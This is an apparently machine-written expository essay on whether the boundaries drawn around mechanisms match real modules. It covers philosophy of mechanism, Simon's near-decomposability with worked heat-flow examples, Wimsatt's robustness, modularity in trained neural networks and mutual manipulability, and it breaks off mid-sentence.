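# Whether the boundaries drawn around mechanisms match real modules

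## Mechanisms, modules and the question about their boundaries

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities together produce a particular phenomenon. Biologists look for the mechanism of protein synthesis, neuroscientists for the mechanism by which one nerve cell signals to the next, and some computer scientists for the mechanism by which a language model completes a sentence. All of them divide a system into parts and draw a line around the parts that matter. Philosophers disagree about whether that line follows a division that exists in the system whether or not anyone studies it, or depends a good deal on the interests of the person who drew it, so that someone with other interests could draw it elsewhere and be equally right.

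### What a mechanism is

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature. This view fits biology badly. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe how cells harvest the energy in food and store it in a molecule called ATP. In the last phase of the process, the ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced is at most one to three. Even if we call this ratio a law, it only restates what needs explaining. The explanation is that the reaction that forms ATP occurs three times along a chain of reactions that ends with the formation of water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis".

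In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) give an influential definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is the chemical synapse. A sending neuron releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Place and timing matter too, since the two neurons must lie close together for the molecules to drift across.

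Other definitions emphasize different features. Glennan (2002), in *Rethinking mechanistic explanation*, treats a mechanism as a complex system of interacting parts, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe it as a structure that performs a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports wide agreement on a less demanding definition, close to the one in the opening sentence above. Under this definition, a mechanism may work only once and need not serve a function. Its parts also need not be modular, though some philosophers had required this. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a mechanism's parts separate cleanly, so this has to be checked for each system.

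Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) compares the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin doesn't change its volume, because any spoonful can replace any other, but the organs of the circulatory system aren't interchangeable, since a kidney cannot do what a heart does.

Every mechanism is a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, a point philosophers sometimes call Glennan's Law. What belongs in a mechanism depends on what is relevant to that phenomenon, so changing the phenomenon can change what belongs. The phenomenon doesn't have to be good for the organism. Craver says that irregular heartbeat has a mechanism, for example, and that mechanism might include scar tissue that no account of healthy pumping would mention.

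### The heart as a worked case

Anyone who explains how the circulation delivers oxygen has to decide which parts to recognise. Craver's list includes hearts (which pump), arteries (which convey), kidneys (which filter) and valves (which direct the flow). Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain the pumping itself, so their parts are the heart's four chambers, four valves and pacemaker. One could also ignore the outlines of the organs and split the system into a lung loop and a body loop, with half the heart in each, because blood from the body enters the right side of the heart, goes to the lungs, returns to the left side and leaves for the body again.

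Where a mechanism ends can depend on how we describe what it does. Craver gives four descriptions of what the heart does: it contracts, it expels blood, it pumps blood through the circulatory system, and it distributes oxygen and calories to the body. A heart can contract alone, but expelling blood requires blood, circulating it requires vessels in the right arrangement, and distributing oxygen requires a supply of oxygen, which brings in the lungs. All four descriptions are true, but each includes more of the body than the one before. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that what researchers first treat as a mechanism's surroundings often turns out to be a larger mechanism that contains it.

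Drawing a boundary around a mechanism also means ignoring some of its connections. To describe the heart by itself, Craver writes, one draws an "idealized dividing line" at its surface and admits a limited number of crossings: the incoming veins, the outgoing arteries and the blood that runs through them. The heart also gives off heat and makes a noise. An account of circulation leaves out both, though a doctor with a stethoscope relies on the noise and an account of body temperature has to include the heat. Craver admits in a footnote that he has also neglected numerous connections that do affect the contraction itself. He defends the omission by saying that a heart can go on beating outside the body, for which he cites B-movies. That defense is reasonable if the question is whether the heart can beat at all, but weak if the question is why it speeds up when a person climbs stairs, because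 nerves and hormones from elsewhere in the body alter the rate.

### Three senses of "module"

A boundary around a part seems easiest to defend where the part is a module, meaning it can work, change or fail largely independently of the other parts. But researchers use the word loosely. *Modularity of the Human Musculoskeletal System* points out that a systems biologist might mean a group of strongly interconnected nodes in a network, while a geneticist might mean a set of genes that are active together.

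In the weakest sense of the word, a module is a part with dense connections inside it and sparse connections to the rest of the system. In the 1960s, Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Modularity of this kind comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough for a part to count as a module.

In a stronger sense, a part is a module if someone could alter it and leave the other parts working by the same rules as before. The alteration can still affect those other parts. Narrowing one artery, for example, may change the pressure in many other places, but the valves still open and close in response to pressure by the same rules. Glennan at one time also required that one could in principle take the part out and study it in another setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement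 perhaps too strong, since some biochemical mechanisms have parts that last only briefly.

The remaining sense is dedication to one function. People who speak of "the face area" or "the language area" of the brain usually mean something like this. A distinct piece of brain tissue can't be assumed to have a distinct job, because nobody has conclusively established how structure and function correspond in the brain, according to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*.

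Anatomy shows that something can be a module in one sense but not another. The valves in the veins all keep blood from running backwards, so as a group they are a module in the sense of being dedicated to one function. Each is also separately alterable, since one valve can leak while the rest work as before. But they are scattered along the veins and affect one another only through the blood, so they are not a densely connected cluster. A kidney's filters and tubules do interact closely inside a clear surface, but the kidney both cleans the blood and helps to regulate blood pressure. Showing that a part is densely connected inside therefore doesn't establish that it has only one function.

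### What it could mean to call a boundary real

In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein argues that people in many of this field's disputes confuse the mechanism in the world with a scientist's model of it. A box in a diagram of the heart, for example, has a sharp edge because someone drew it that way. People who call that boundary real are making a claim about the heart itself, and they may mean any of three things.

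The most modest claim is that causal structure exists regardless of who investigates it. Blood circulated before William Harvey described its path in 1628, and some organs would interact more strongly than others even if nobody had measured them. Investigators can disregard such patterns, but if they draw boundaries that cut across many strong interactions, they will probably struggle to find simple generalisations about how the resulting pieces affect one another. Many philosophers of mechanism accept at least this much, though they disagree about how messy the world's causal structure is.

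A further claim is that independent methods find the same boundary. If an anatomist traced the outline of the kidney by dissection, and a physiologist separately found that filtering takes place within the same outline, that would be decent evidence that neither invented it. The strength of the evidence depends on how independent the methods are. Two computer programs that both search for dense clusters may agree because they share an assumption. Disagreement would not settle much either, because one method may detect a real structure that the other cannot.

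The strongest claim is that only one way of drawing the boundaries is correct. The circulation can be divided into a lung loop and a body loop, following the path of the blood, or into heart, lungs and vessels, following differences in tissue. Someone can accept that both structures exist and deny that either is the only correct division. Glennan and Phyllis Illari take a position of this kind in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. They hold that there are many ways to divide up the world, but that the world constrains them. Specifying the phenomenon to be explained narrows the options but may not leave just one. If the phenomenon is oxygen delivery, the heart and lungs both belong to the mechanism, but it remains open whether to divide it by organ or by loop.

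### Neural networks, and how researchers intervene on them

These claims are hard to test in living tissue, because nobody can record every cell in a brain or freely change one thing at a time. They are easier to test in artificial neural networks, because a researcher with a copy of the network can read and alter every number in it.

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. Its basic unit is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

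activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. A common choice for f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. The activation is the neuron's output, a number that varies from one input to the next. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones.

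Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads. The model splits a text into words or fragments of words and keeps a list of numbers for each position. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the text so far for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and combines information in those proportions. In a sentence that begins "Mary thanked John because she", a head might carry information from "Mary" to "she". Each layer has many heads, and each head adds its result to a running total that all later layers use. A head can therefore affect almost any later part of the model, so the separate boxes in an architecture diagram are not evidence that the parts interact weakly.

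Engineers define a network's neurons, heads and layers explicitly in code, but these may be the wrong parts for an explanation. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that a single neuron in isolation often reveals little about its contribution to the whole, which is why researchers look for larger units. One such unit is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce one behaviour. Rabiza's example is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves. They sorted neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families, then traced the weights from the curve-detecting neurons back to the input. Simple edge filters fed detectors of rough lines, which fed detectors of lines and early curves, which fed the curve detectors. This arrangement formed during training and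 was not designed by an engineer, but the researchers still had to decide which neurons made up a family and which components to count as primary.

Weights show which components could influence which others. To learn what a component contributes on actual inputs, researchers intervene. In ablation, they replace the component's activity with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many inputs, or its activation on an unrelated input, and compare the network's output with that of the intact network. These replacements can give different results. For instance, later layers may never have received a zero from that component in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of the component's contribution.

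Patching replaces a component's activity with the activity it has on another input. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one attention head's output with the stored one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. To measure the shift, let m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome":

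share restored = (m after patching − m on Colosseum) / (m on Eiffel Tower − m on Colosseum)

A result of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a result of 1 means it moved the answer the whole way. Both procedures return a number for any component the researcher chooses, whether or not it is a module in any sense.

There are five main positions on where the boundaries belong. One places them where interactions are weak, so that a part is whatever interacts much more strongly within itself than with its surroundings. Another counts something as a component if altering it alters the phenomenon and altering the phenomenon alters it. On a third, more recent view, the best division is the one that gives the shortest accurate description of the system. Perspectivists hold that the causal structure of the world permits several divisions and that inquirers choose among them according to their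 purposes. Critics such as Michael Silberstein deny that a system such as the brain can be understood by dividing it into localised parts.

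## Weak coupling as the mark of a real boundary

The best case for real boundaries rests on near-decomposability, the pattern of strong interactions within parts and weak ones between them. An investigator can measure the strength of an interaction, and the result doesn't depend on what she wants to explain. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon developed the idea in detail and argued that much of the natural and social world fits it.

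### Short run and long run

Simon imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulating walls separate the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building has nearly one temperature.

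He concludes from cases like this that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves in the short run approximately as if the other parts were absent, and that in the long run the other parts affect it only in aggregate. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, someone predicting the temperature of one room needs one reading from each neighbouring room and can ignore how heat moves among the cubicles inside it.

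Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already given the mathematics. Suppose a table A lists how strongly each variable in a system affects every other from one moment to the next. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, write the condition like this:

A = A* + εC

Here A* contains only interactions within parts, C adds the interactions between them, and ε is a small number that scales C. If ε were zero, the parts would be independent. Ando and Simon showed that when ε is small enough, the system behaves like the sum of two simpler systems. One is a set of independent parts, which accounts for the short run. The other has one variable for each part and accounts for the long run. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010) describes their practical aim, which was to predict an economy's long-run equilibrium from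 short-run observations.

A building with four cells is small enough to work out by hand. Cells A1 and A2 share one room, and B1 and B2 share another. Heat flows at rate 1 between cells in the same room and at rate e between each A cell and each B cell. For A1 this gives:

rate of change of A1 = (A2 − A1) + e(B1 − A1) + e(B2 − A1)

The other three cells have equations of the same form. If we subtract A2's equation from A1's, the temperatures in room B cancel out, and the difference between the two cells turns out to shrink at rate 2 + 2e. If we instead average the equations within each room and subtract one average from the other, the difference between the rooms shrinks at rate 4e. Both differences decay exponentially:

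A1 − A2 at time t = (A1 − A2 at the start) × exp(−(2 + 2e)t)

average of A − average of B at time t = (that difference at the start) × exp(−4et)

Let e be 0.01, so the two rates are 2.02 and 0.04, and let A1, A2, B1 and B2 start at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees. The cells in each room begin 20 degrees apart, and the rooms average 20 and 10. At time 2.5, the cells in each room differ by only about 0.13 degrees, while the room averages are still about 19.5 and 10.5. By then, a second thermometer in each room would add almost no information. The averages converge much more slowly, and at time 50 they are still about 15.7 and 14.3.

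Someone could instead pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. But at time 2.5 the two cells in each pair still differ by about 9 degrees, so the pair's average describes neither cell, and one thermometer per pair is not enough. Whether the simpler description works does not depend on which boundaries she prefers, and this is a strong reason to think that the boundary between the rooms is a fact about the building.

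The same test works on less tidy systems. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, ran it on a simulated power grid, a standard test case made of three copies of a smaller grid joined by a few links. When they replaced all the variables in one copy with a single variable, the rest of the simulation ran much as before. When they instead divided the grid arbitrarily in two and did the same to one part, the simulation departed badly from the original.

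If e is 1 in the four-cell building, both rates equal 4. Each cell exchanges heat equally with the other three, so temperature differences between the rooms disappear as fast as differences within them. There may still be a wall that an architect would draw, but it no longer marks a boundary for heat, which is a reason not to assume that a visible edge is also a causal one.

Simon admits that near-decomposability is a demanding property, since only a tiny fraction of the possible tables of interaction strengths have their large numbers gathered into separate blocks. He still thinks that nature contains many nearly decomposable systems, and his best example is chemical. A typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a water molecule together, has an energy of around 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while a hydrogen bond, which can link one water molecule to another, has about 10. Grouping atoms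 by their strong bonds therefore picks out molecules. Simon explains that such a gap can arise because atoms can form only a limited number of covalent bonds. The atoms in a water molecule use up theirs on one another, so only weaker attractions remain for anything outside.

Simon's social examples are looser. Members of a department usually deal with one another more than with people in other departments, so departmental boundaries act somewhat like the walls in the building. In an economy, the price of a good depends mainly on a few other goods and some broad averages, but he has to make an exception for consumption, which he notes is tied strongly to most other sectors. He also points out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions between distant parts. Someone looking for modules in a brain therefore can't simply look for lumps of tissue.

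Whether a system is nearly decomposable can depend on which process one studies, so boundaries that are good for one process may be poor for another. Shpak and colleagues examined fitness landscapes, which assign each possible genotype a level of reproductive success. A population may settle quickly around one successful genotype and its near relatives but move only slowly to another such cluster, much as heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. The researchers found that a wide range of landscapes are nearly decomposable if mutation is rare enough, though some only trivially. The condition is hard to meet when evolution works through recombination, which mixes genetic material from two parents.

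### When several methods find the same line

We would have better evidence that the building's rooms are separate parts if sound and air also moved much less easily between rooms than within them. A boundary that appeared only in the heat readings would still be real, but we might learn little from it about what else happens in the building.

The philosopher William Wimsatt made this kind of agreement a test of what is real. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), he calls something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in various independent ways. He argues from probability. If three methods each have a one in five chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is less than one in a hundred. He doesn't claim that this gives certainty, and he thinks philosophers have worried too much about it.

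Most of the difficulty lies in establishing independence. Wimsatt discusses the mesosome, a structure that microscopists saw in bacteria and took for a new organelle. It appeared under a variety of treatments, which was some evidence that it was real. But its size and number varied with the method of preparation in ways that made little sense for a real organelle, and by the mid-1980s biologists could produce or avoid it almost at will. It was an inward fold of the cell membrane caused by preparing the cells. Wimsatt also discusses intelligence tests. Designers of newer tests chose questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests, so their agreement was not a separate check on either.

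Wimsatt had earlier applied similar thinking to parts and their boundaries in *Complexity and Organization*, which begins from Simon's 1962 paper. If scientists from several fields each divide the same object by their own field's standards, the object is descriptively simple in Wimsatt's sense when their boundaries coincide, and descriptively complex when the boundaries cut across one another. Dividing a piece of granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity gives roughly the same grains each time, so it is descriptively simple. A fruit fly is descriptively complex, because maps of its organs, cell types and biochemical reactions have boundaries in different places.

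An organism can be highly structured and still fail the test of coinciding boundaries. *Parts as proxies* (2014) makes this point about function, warning biologists against counting an organism's visible parts to estimate how many functions it has. Its example of a function that crosses the boundaries between parts is the fight-or-flight response, which involves the heart, the lungs, the muscles and several glands.

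Coinciding boundaries are good evidence for a module, but their absence is weaker evidence against one. The maps of the fly's organs and of its biochemistry may each follow weak points in a different kind of interaction. A realist can accept both maps, as with the two ways of dividing the circulation, but she can't speak of *the* parts of a fly without saying which interactions she means. Wimsatt also allows for a harder case, which he calls a causal thicket, where the connections are so dense that no such map captures the organisation well. He suspects that much of what psychologists and social scientists study is at least partly like this.

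### Why systems would come to have parts

If nearly decomposable systems are so rare among conceivable systems, there is probably a reason the world contains many of them. Simon suggests one with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls from customers keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

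Let p be the chance of an interruption while either man adds one part. Tempus finishes a watch that he has started with probability (1 − p)^1000, and Hora finishes a unit with probability (1 − p)^10. If p is 0.01, Tempus succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts and Hora about nine times in ten. Simon then multiplies three ratios to find how much longer Tempus takes:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000

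The 111 is the number of assemblies Hora has to complete (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), whereas Tempus completes only one. The next ratio compares the work lost to an interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. The last ratio compares their chances of finishing an assembly they start, which are about 20,000 times higher for Hora.

The estimate favors Hora too much because it counts only five parts for each of his attempts, although nine attempts in ten succeed and take all ten parts. Tempus can expect to put about 2.3 million parts in place per finished watch and Hora about 1,200, so the ratio is nearer 2,000. This hardly weakens the argument, and Simon himself warns against taking the number seriously. His general lesson for evolution is that complex things arise far sooner if there are stable stages on the way, and that no designer has to plan those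 stages, because whatever happens to be stable lasts long enough for something else to be built from it.

The story gives a reason to expect complex things to contain pieces that could once hold together alone, but it doesn't follow that those pieces interact weakly now. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that produce most of their ATP, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. After more than a billion years inside other cells, they can no longer survive on their own, and most of our cells couldn't survive without them.

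Another of Simon's examples is closer to modules in a working system. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would test about fifty billion billion on average. But if the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, she can set the dials one at a time in about 500 trials. This works because she can leave each dial alone once it clicks. The clicks would be of little use if turning one dial changed the correct settings of the others. For the same reason, evolution should improve an organism more easily if a change to one part doesn't spoil the others.

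In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated electronic circuits by copying the more successful ones with random changes. The circuits were generally tangled when the task stayed the same, but they evolved separate modules for subproblems when the researchers kept switching between tasks that combined the same subproblems in different ways. A circuit with these modules could adapt to a switch by changing how it combined their outputs, while a tangled one needed more rewiring.

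Clune, Mouret and Lipson, in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), evolved modular neural networks in simulation without changing the task. They favoured networks that performed well and had low connection costs. Modular networks evolved far more readily this way than under selection for performance alone. It is reasonable to assume that connections are costly in animals, since nerve fibres take up space and consume energy.

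Neither team selected for modularity itself, but both supplied the pressure that produced the modules, either a changing task with shared subproblems or a penalty for wiring. The simulations make it plausible that evolution would produce modules under such conditions, but they can't establish how often, or how strongly, real lineages faced those conditions.

### Modules in trained networks

Artificial neural networks are ordinarily trained without either pressure in an obvious form. The designer usually keeps the training objective fixed, and the program can link any neuron in one layer to any in the next with little extra computation. So it is worth knowing whether modules appear anyway.

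Early work suggested that trained neural networks do, to a degree, divide into weakly connected groups. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues treated each network's weights as connection strengths and used an algorithm to divide the network into groups with weak links between them. Many of the trained networks divided more cleanly than comparison networks with the same weights in random positions. Of the neural network results discussed here, this is the closest to modules arising on their own. The finding is still modest, because the networks were relatively small and a network can divide more cleanly than a random one while keeping many connections between its groups. It also isn't direct evidence that each group has its own function. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, add that the method is impractical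 for large networks and requires choosing the number of groups in advance.

More recent work gives reason to doubt that ordinary training will produce clean modules, even when the task divides naturally into separate parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) gave a small network four input numbers and asked for four outputs, each depending on just one of the inputs. Four separate channels would solve this task, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the signals in their early layers and separated them again before the output. Mixing works equally well, and there are vastly more ways to do it than to keep the signals apart.

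Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the neurons during training. They made the variance of each neuron's noise proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. With α at 0, the amount of noise did not depend on activity, and no modules appeared. With α at 1 or 2, more active neurons were noisier, as they tend to be in brains, and the network separated into four channels.

They also derived a penalty that has much the same effect without any randomness. It adds up, over all the connections from one layer to the next,

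(weight of the connection)² × |activity of the sending neuron|^α

and training then has to keep this total low as well as getting the answers right. When α is 0, the activity drops out and leaves the sum of the squared weights, which is a standard penalty in machine learning. Mixing signals together needn't raise that sum, so the penalty gives training no reason to keep them apart. Noise that grows with activity does give a reason. A mixed network relies on irrelevant signals cancelling out exactly before they reach an output, and the noise spoils the cancellation.

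The modules in this study followed the structure of the task fairly closely. In one variation, Qian and colleagues made the network blend two of the four inputs before applying the functions. The first layer then had three modules, one of which handled the blend, and the later layers had four. When the blending had to come last, it appeared only in the final layer. The penalty was the same in both cases, so it is unlikely to explain this difference on its own.

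The researchers induced these modules, however, by adding noise or a penalty to small networks, and they had built the tasks from separable pieces. The training data needed also rose exponentially with the number of pieces. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training so that a network won't depend too heavily on any of them, also led to modular connections in this experiment. Engineers who use dropout may therefore be encouraging modules without meaning to, though the experiment doesn't establish that this happens in large models.

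Soligo and colleagues induced modules in networks that control a simple agent moving around a grid. They gave every neuron a position and penalised longer connections more heavily, similar to the wiring penalty in the evolutionary simulations. They also let neurons swap places during training. As they raised the penalty, the networks separated into modules that each dealt with movement along one axis, such as left and right or up and down. At the point where the modules emerged, the agent's average score had fallen by 11.4% in a task of avoiding moving obstacles and by 12.5% in a three-dimensional version of it, but by only 0.8% in a task of going to the correct key.

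Their study also tests Wimsatt's advice about independence. They divided each network in two ways, once by the weights between neurons and once by which neurons tended to be active together. The two divisions agreed fairly well, especially under strong penalties. But the program that produced the division by weights merged groups partly to increase that agreement, so some of the agreement came from the method, much as it did with the intelligence tests.

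Altering the networks provided a more independent check. When Soligo and colleagues effectively disabled one module in a three-dimensional network, by setting all its parameters to a large negative number, forward and backward moves fell by 83%. Disabling a module in one of the key networks cut up and down moves by 95%. The effects were less even in a network trained with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut its moves by 91% and disabling the other cut its moves by only 42%. The penalty also did not produce several modules on every task. A network trained in the same way to play the video game Pong, where the player moves only up and down, ended up with one.

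The closest comparable work on language models is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao and colleagues trained small transformers with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. They then removed whatever a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark with the right character. The remaining circuits were much smaller than those they found in ordinary models of similar ability, and in some cases simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. Such models are inefficient to train and run. Because the researchers imposed the sparsity, the structure here was also induced.

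A network can also have few connections without having modules. Qian and colleagues found that a standard penalty for encouraging fewer connections gave one of their simple networks sparse wiring but no clusters. Sparsity can make it much easier to trace which components of a transformer contribute to a behaviour, even if the transformer doesn't divide into parts that operate separately. The circuits for different tasks may be separate or may share many components.

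An induced module is no less real than one that arose unprompted. The channels in these small networks exist in the weights whatever their origin, just as Hora's subassemblies exist in his watches. But a module's origin does affect how far one can generalise from it. A network trained under a wiring penalty is poor evidence about the internal structure of a network trained without one.

### How weak is weak enough

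One objection is that coupling comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and whoever does so also seems to choose the boundary. Simon more or less concedes the premise when he says that the number of nearly decomposable systems depends on "how good an approximation we insist upon".

This table shows the effect of the choice in the four-cell building. The last column gives the temperature difference left between the rooms, as a share of its starting value, when the difference between cells within each room has fallen to 1% of its starting value.

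| e | Rate within a room (2 + 2e) | Rate between rooms (4e) | Difference between rooms still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1% |

No row marks the point at which the rooms stop being parts. But each percentage follows from the strength of the couplings and stays the same whatever definition of "part" we adopt. Two people who disagree about whether to call the rooms modules when e is 0.1 can agree on every fact about the building and differ only about how much error to accept.

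*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois 1975) shows how the error in the simplified description depends on the strongest coupling between parts and on some features of the parts themselves. In the four-cell building, the room averages give exactly the right answer, because each cell touches both cells in the other room equally. An error appears if the four cells are instead in a row, in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, so that heat passes between the rooms only through A2 and B1, at rate e. If we treat each room as having a single temperature, we predict that the difference between the rooms will eventually shrink at rate e. The true rate is slower, because A2 and B1 are closer in temperature than the room averages are, so less heat passes between them. The prediction is about 0.5% too high when e is 0.01, about 5% too high when it is 0.1, and about 70% too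 high when it is 1.

When e is 0.01, for example, the exact cut-off hardly matters, because every cut-off between 0.01 and 1 puts the boundary in the same place. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) describes near decomposability in roughly this way, as requiring interactions at different levels to differ by orders of magnitude. Covalent and hydrogen bonds differ by nearly one order of magnitude, so two chemists with somewhat different standards will still agree about where a water molecule ends. Ionic bonds generally fall between the two in strength, and agreement is less secure there. A crystal of table salt is a continuous lattice of charged atoms, and no particular pair stands out as a molecule.

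Time scale is a harder problem than the cut-off. Yu and colleagues think the original theory asks too much, because it requires every part to settle internally before any part exchanges much with the others, and it also requires every component to belong to exactly one part. They see little reason for large and varied networks to be so uniform. They replace the yes-or-no question with a score for each group of components at each time scale. To compute it, they imagine a walker who moves at random from one component to another along the connections:

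score = (retention + mixing) / 2

Retention is the probability that the walker has not yet left the group. Mixing measures how little the position of a walker that stays inside depends on where it started. Both range from 0 to 1, and a good part scores highly on both because the walker quickly gets everywhere inside it and rarely leaves. On the power grid, the three true copies scored 0.753, 0.753 and 0.807, and the two pieces of the arbitrary division scored 0.611 and 0.646.

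The best-scoring group depends on how long the walker has been moving. At time zero, any single component gets a perfect score, and after an unlimited time so does the whole network. In between, the best-scoring group can stay the same for a while and then change abruptly. Yu and colleagues built a network of 256 components in which groups of 16 sat inside groups of 64. As time passed, the best group around a given component grew from 1 component to 16, then to 64, and then to all 256. The parts of this network therefore depend on the time scale, but once a time scale is chosen, the network's structure determines what they are.

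Their score also picks out parts that a search for dense clusters would miss. On a chart of the metabolic reactions around citric acid, it detected the Krebs cycle, a ring of reactions in which each substance turns into the next. Biochemists have long treated the cycle as a unit, but most programs that search for dense clusters don't find it because a ring has few internal connections.

The objection succeeds against some systems. If the interactions range evenly from strong to weak, with no gap anywhere, each small change in the cut-off moves the boundary a little, and no single grouping stays best over any span of time. Weak coupling then gives no reason to prefer one boundary to another close to it. Simon suggests that if important systems are complex without having separable parts, they may largely escape our observation because we can't understand them. The world may then look more orderly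 than it is, because the orderly portions are the ones we can follow. He thinks the watchmaker argument explains at least half of why so much appears to come in parts, but he leaves open how much of the rest is due to the limits of our understanding.

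## Boundaries fixed by what changes what

Measuring how strongly parts interact may show that the heart is a separate organ, but not whether it belongs to the mechanism for remembering a word. That depends on which parts matter to remembering. Many philosophers of mechanism think experiments can settle this once the investigator has chosen the phenomenon. They place a part inside the mechanism's boundary if altering the part changes the phenomenon and setting the phenomenon going changes the part.

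### Mutual manipulability

Craver gave this idea its best-known form in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), where he called it mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it for a system S that does something, ψ, and an entity X that does something, φ. X's φ-ing belongs to the mechanism for S's ψ-ing if:

- X is part of S;
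- under the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
- under those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The changes have to come from ideal interventions, a notion Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on a supposed cause can change the supposed effect only through that cause. To test whether barometers cause storms, someone has to move the needle by hand rather than wait for the air pressure to drop, because the drop moves the needle and brings the storm by separate routes.

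The main example in the 2021 paper is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. A researcher can test whether the firing of a sensory neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism behind this response. It does if the worm stays put when she silences the neuron and taps the head, the worm reverses when she drives the neuron with an electric current and no tap, and recordings show that the neuron fires when she taps the head.

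Craver wanted the criterion to exclude things that merely accompany a phenomenon or sustain it from the background. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when people do mental tasks. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote a passage where Craver excludes this increase from the mechanism for the task, because preventing the increase wouldn't stop anyone from doing the task.

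The heart fails the test in the other direction. In word-stem completion, a common memory task, a person sees the first few letters of a word and supplies the rest. She can't do this if her heart stops, but showing her a few letters doesn't ordinarily change her heartbeat. Craver therefore treats the heart as background. Kaiser and Krickel explain in *Individuation of Cross-Cutting Causal Systems in Cognitive Science and Behavioral Ecology* how this can go wrong. Swapping highly emotional words for calmer ones slows the heart, which then passes the test in both directions.

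Some philosophers respond by also requiring causal specificity, which means that the manipulations must produce particular changes, not just switch something on or off. Stopping the heart ends every mental task, but no adjustment to it will make someone write "strange" instead of "strong". This seems like the right kind of fix, but specificity comes in degrees. The brain systems that keep a person alert also affect nearly every task, and it is much less obvious that an account of memory should leave them out.

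Even without emotional words, the original criterion has a gap. Craver's test for irrelevance requires manipulation to fail in both directions. The heart and the blood flow each fail in only one, and Craver and colleagues accept that such cases are indeterminate, so strictly speaking the criterion excludes neither.

### Changing one law at a time

We can learn about a part by experimenting on it only if the rest of the system still follows the same rules. If silencing the neuron also rewired the worm's muscles, we would learn little about the neuron from the worm's failure to reverse. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition*, require this of correct causal descriptions. They call a set of causal equations modular if an intervention that sets one variable overrides only that variable's equation.

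Suppose that two equations describe the worm, with made-up numbers:

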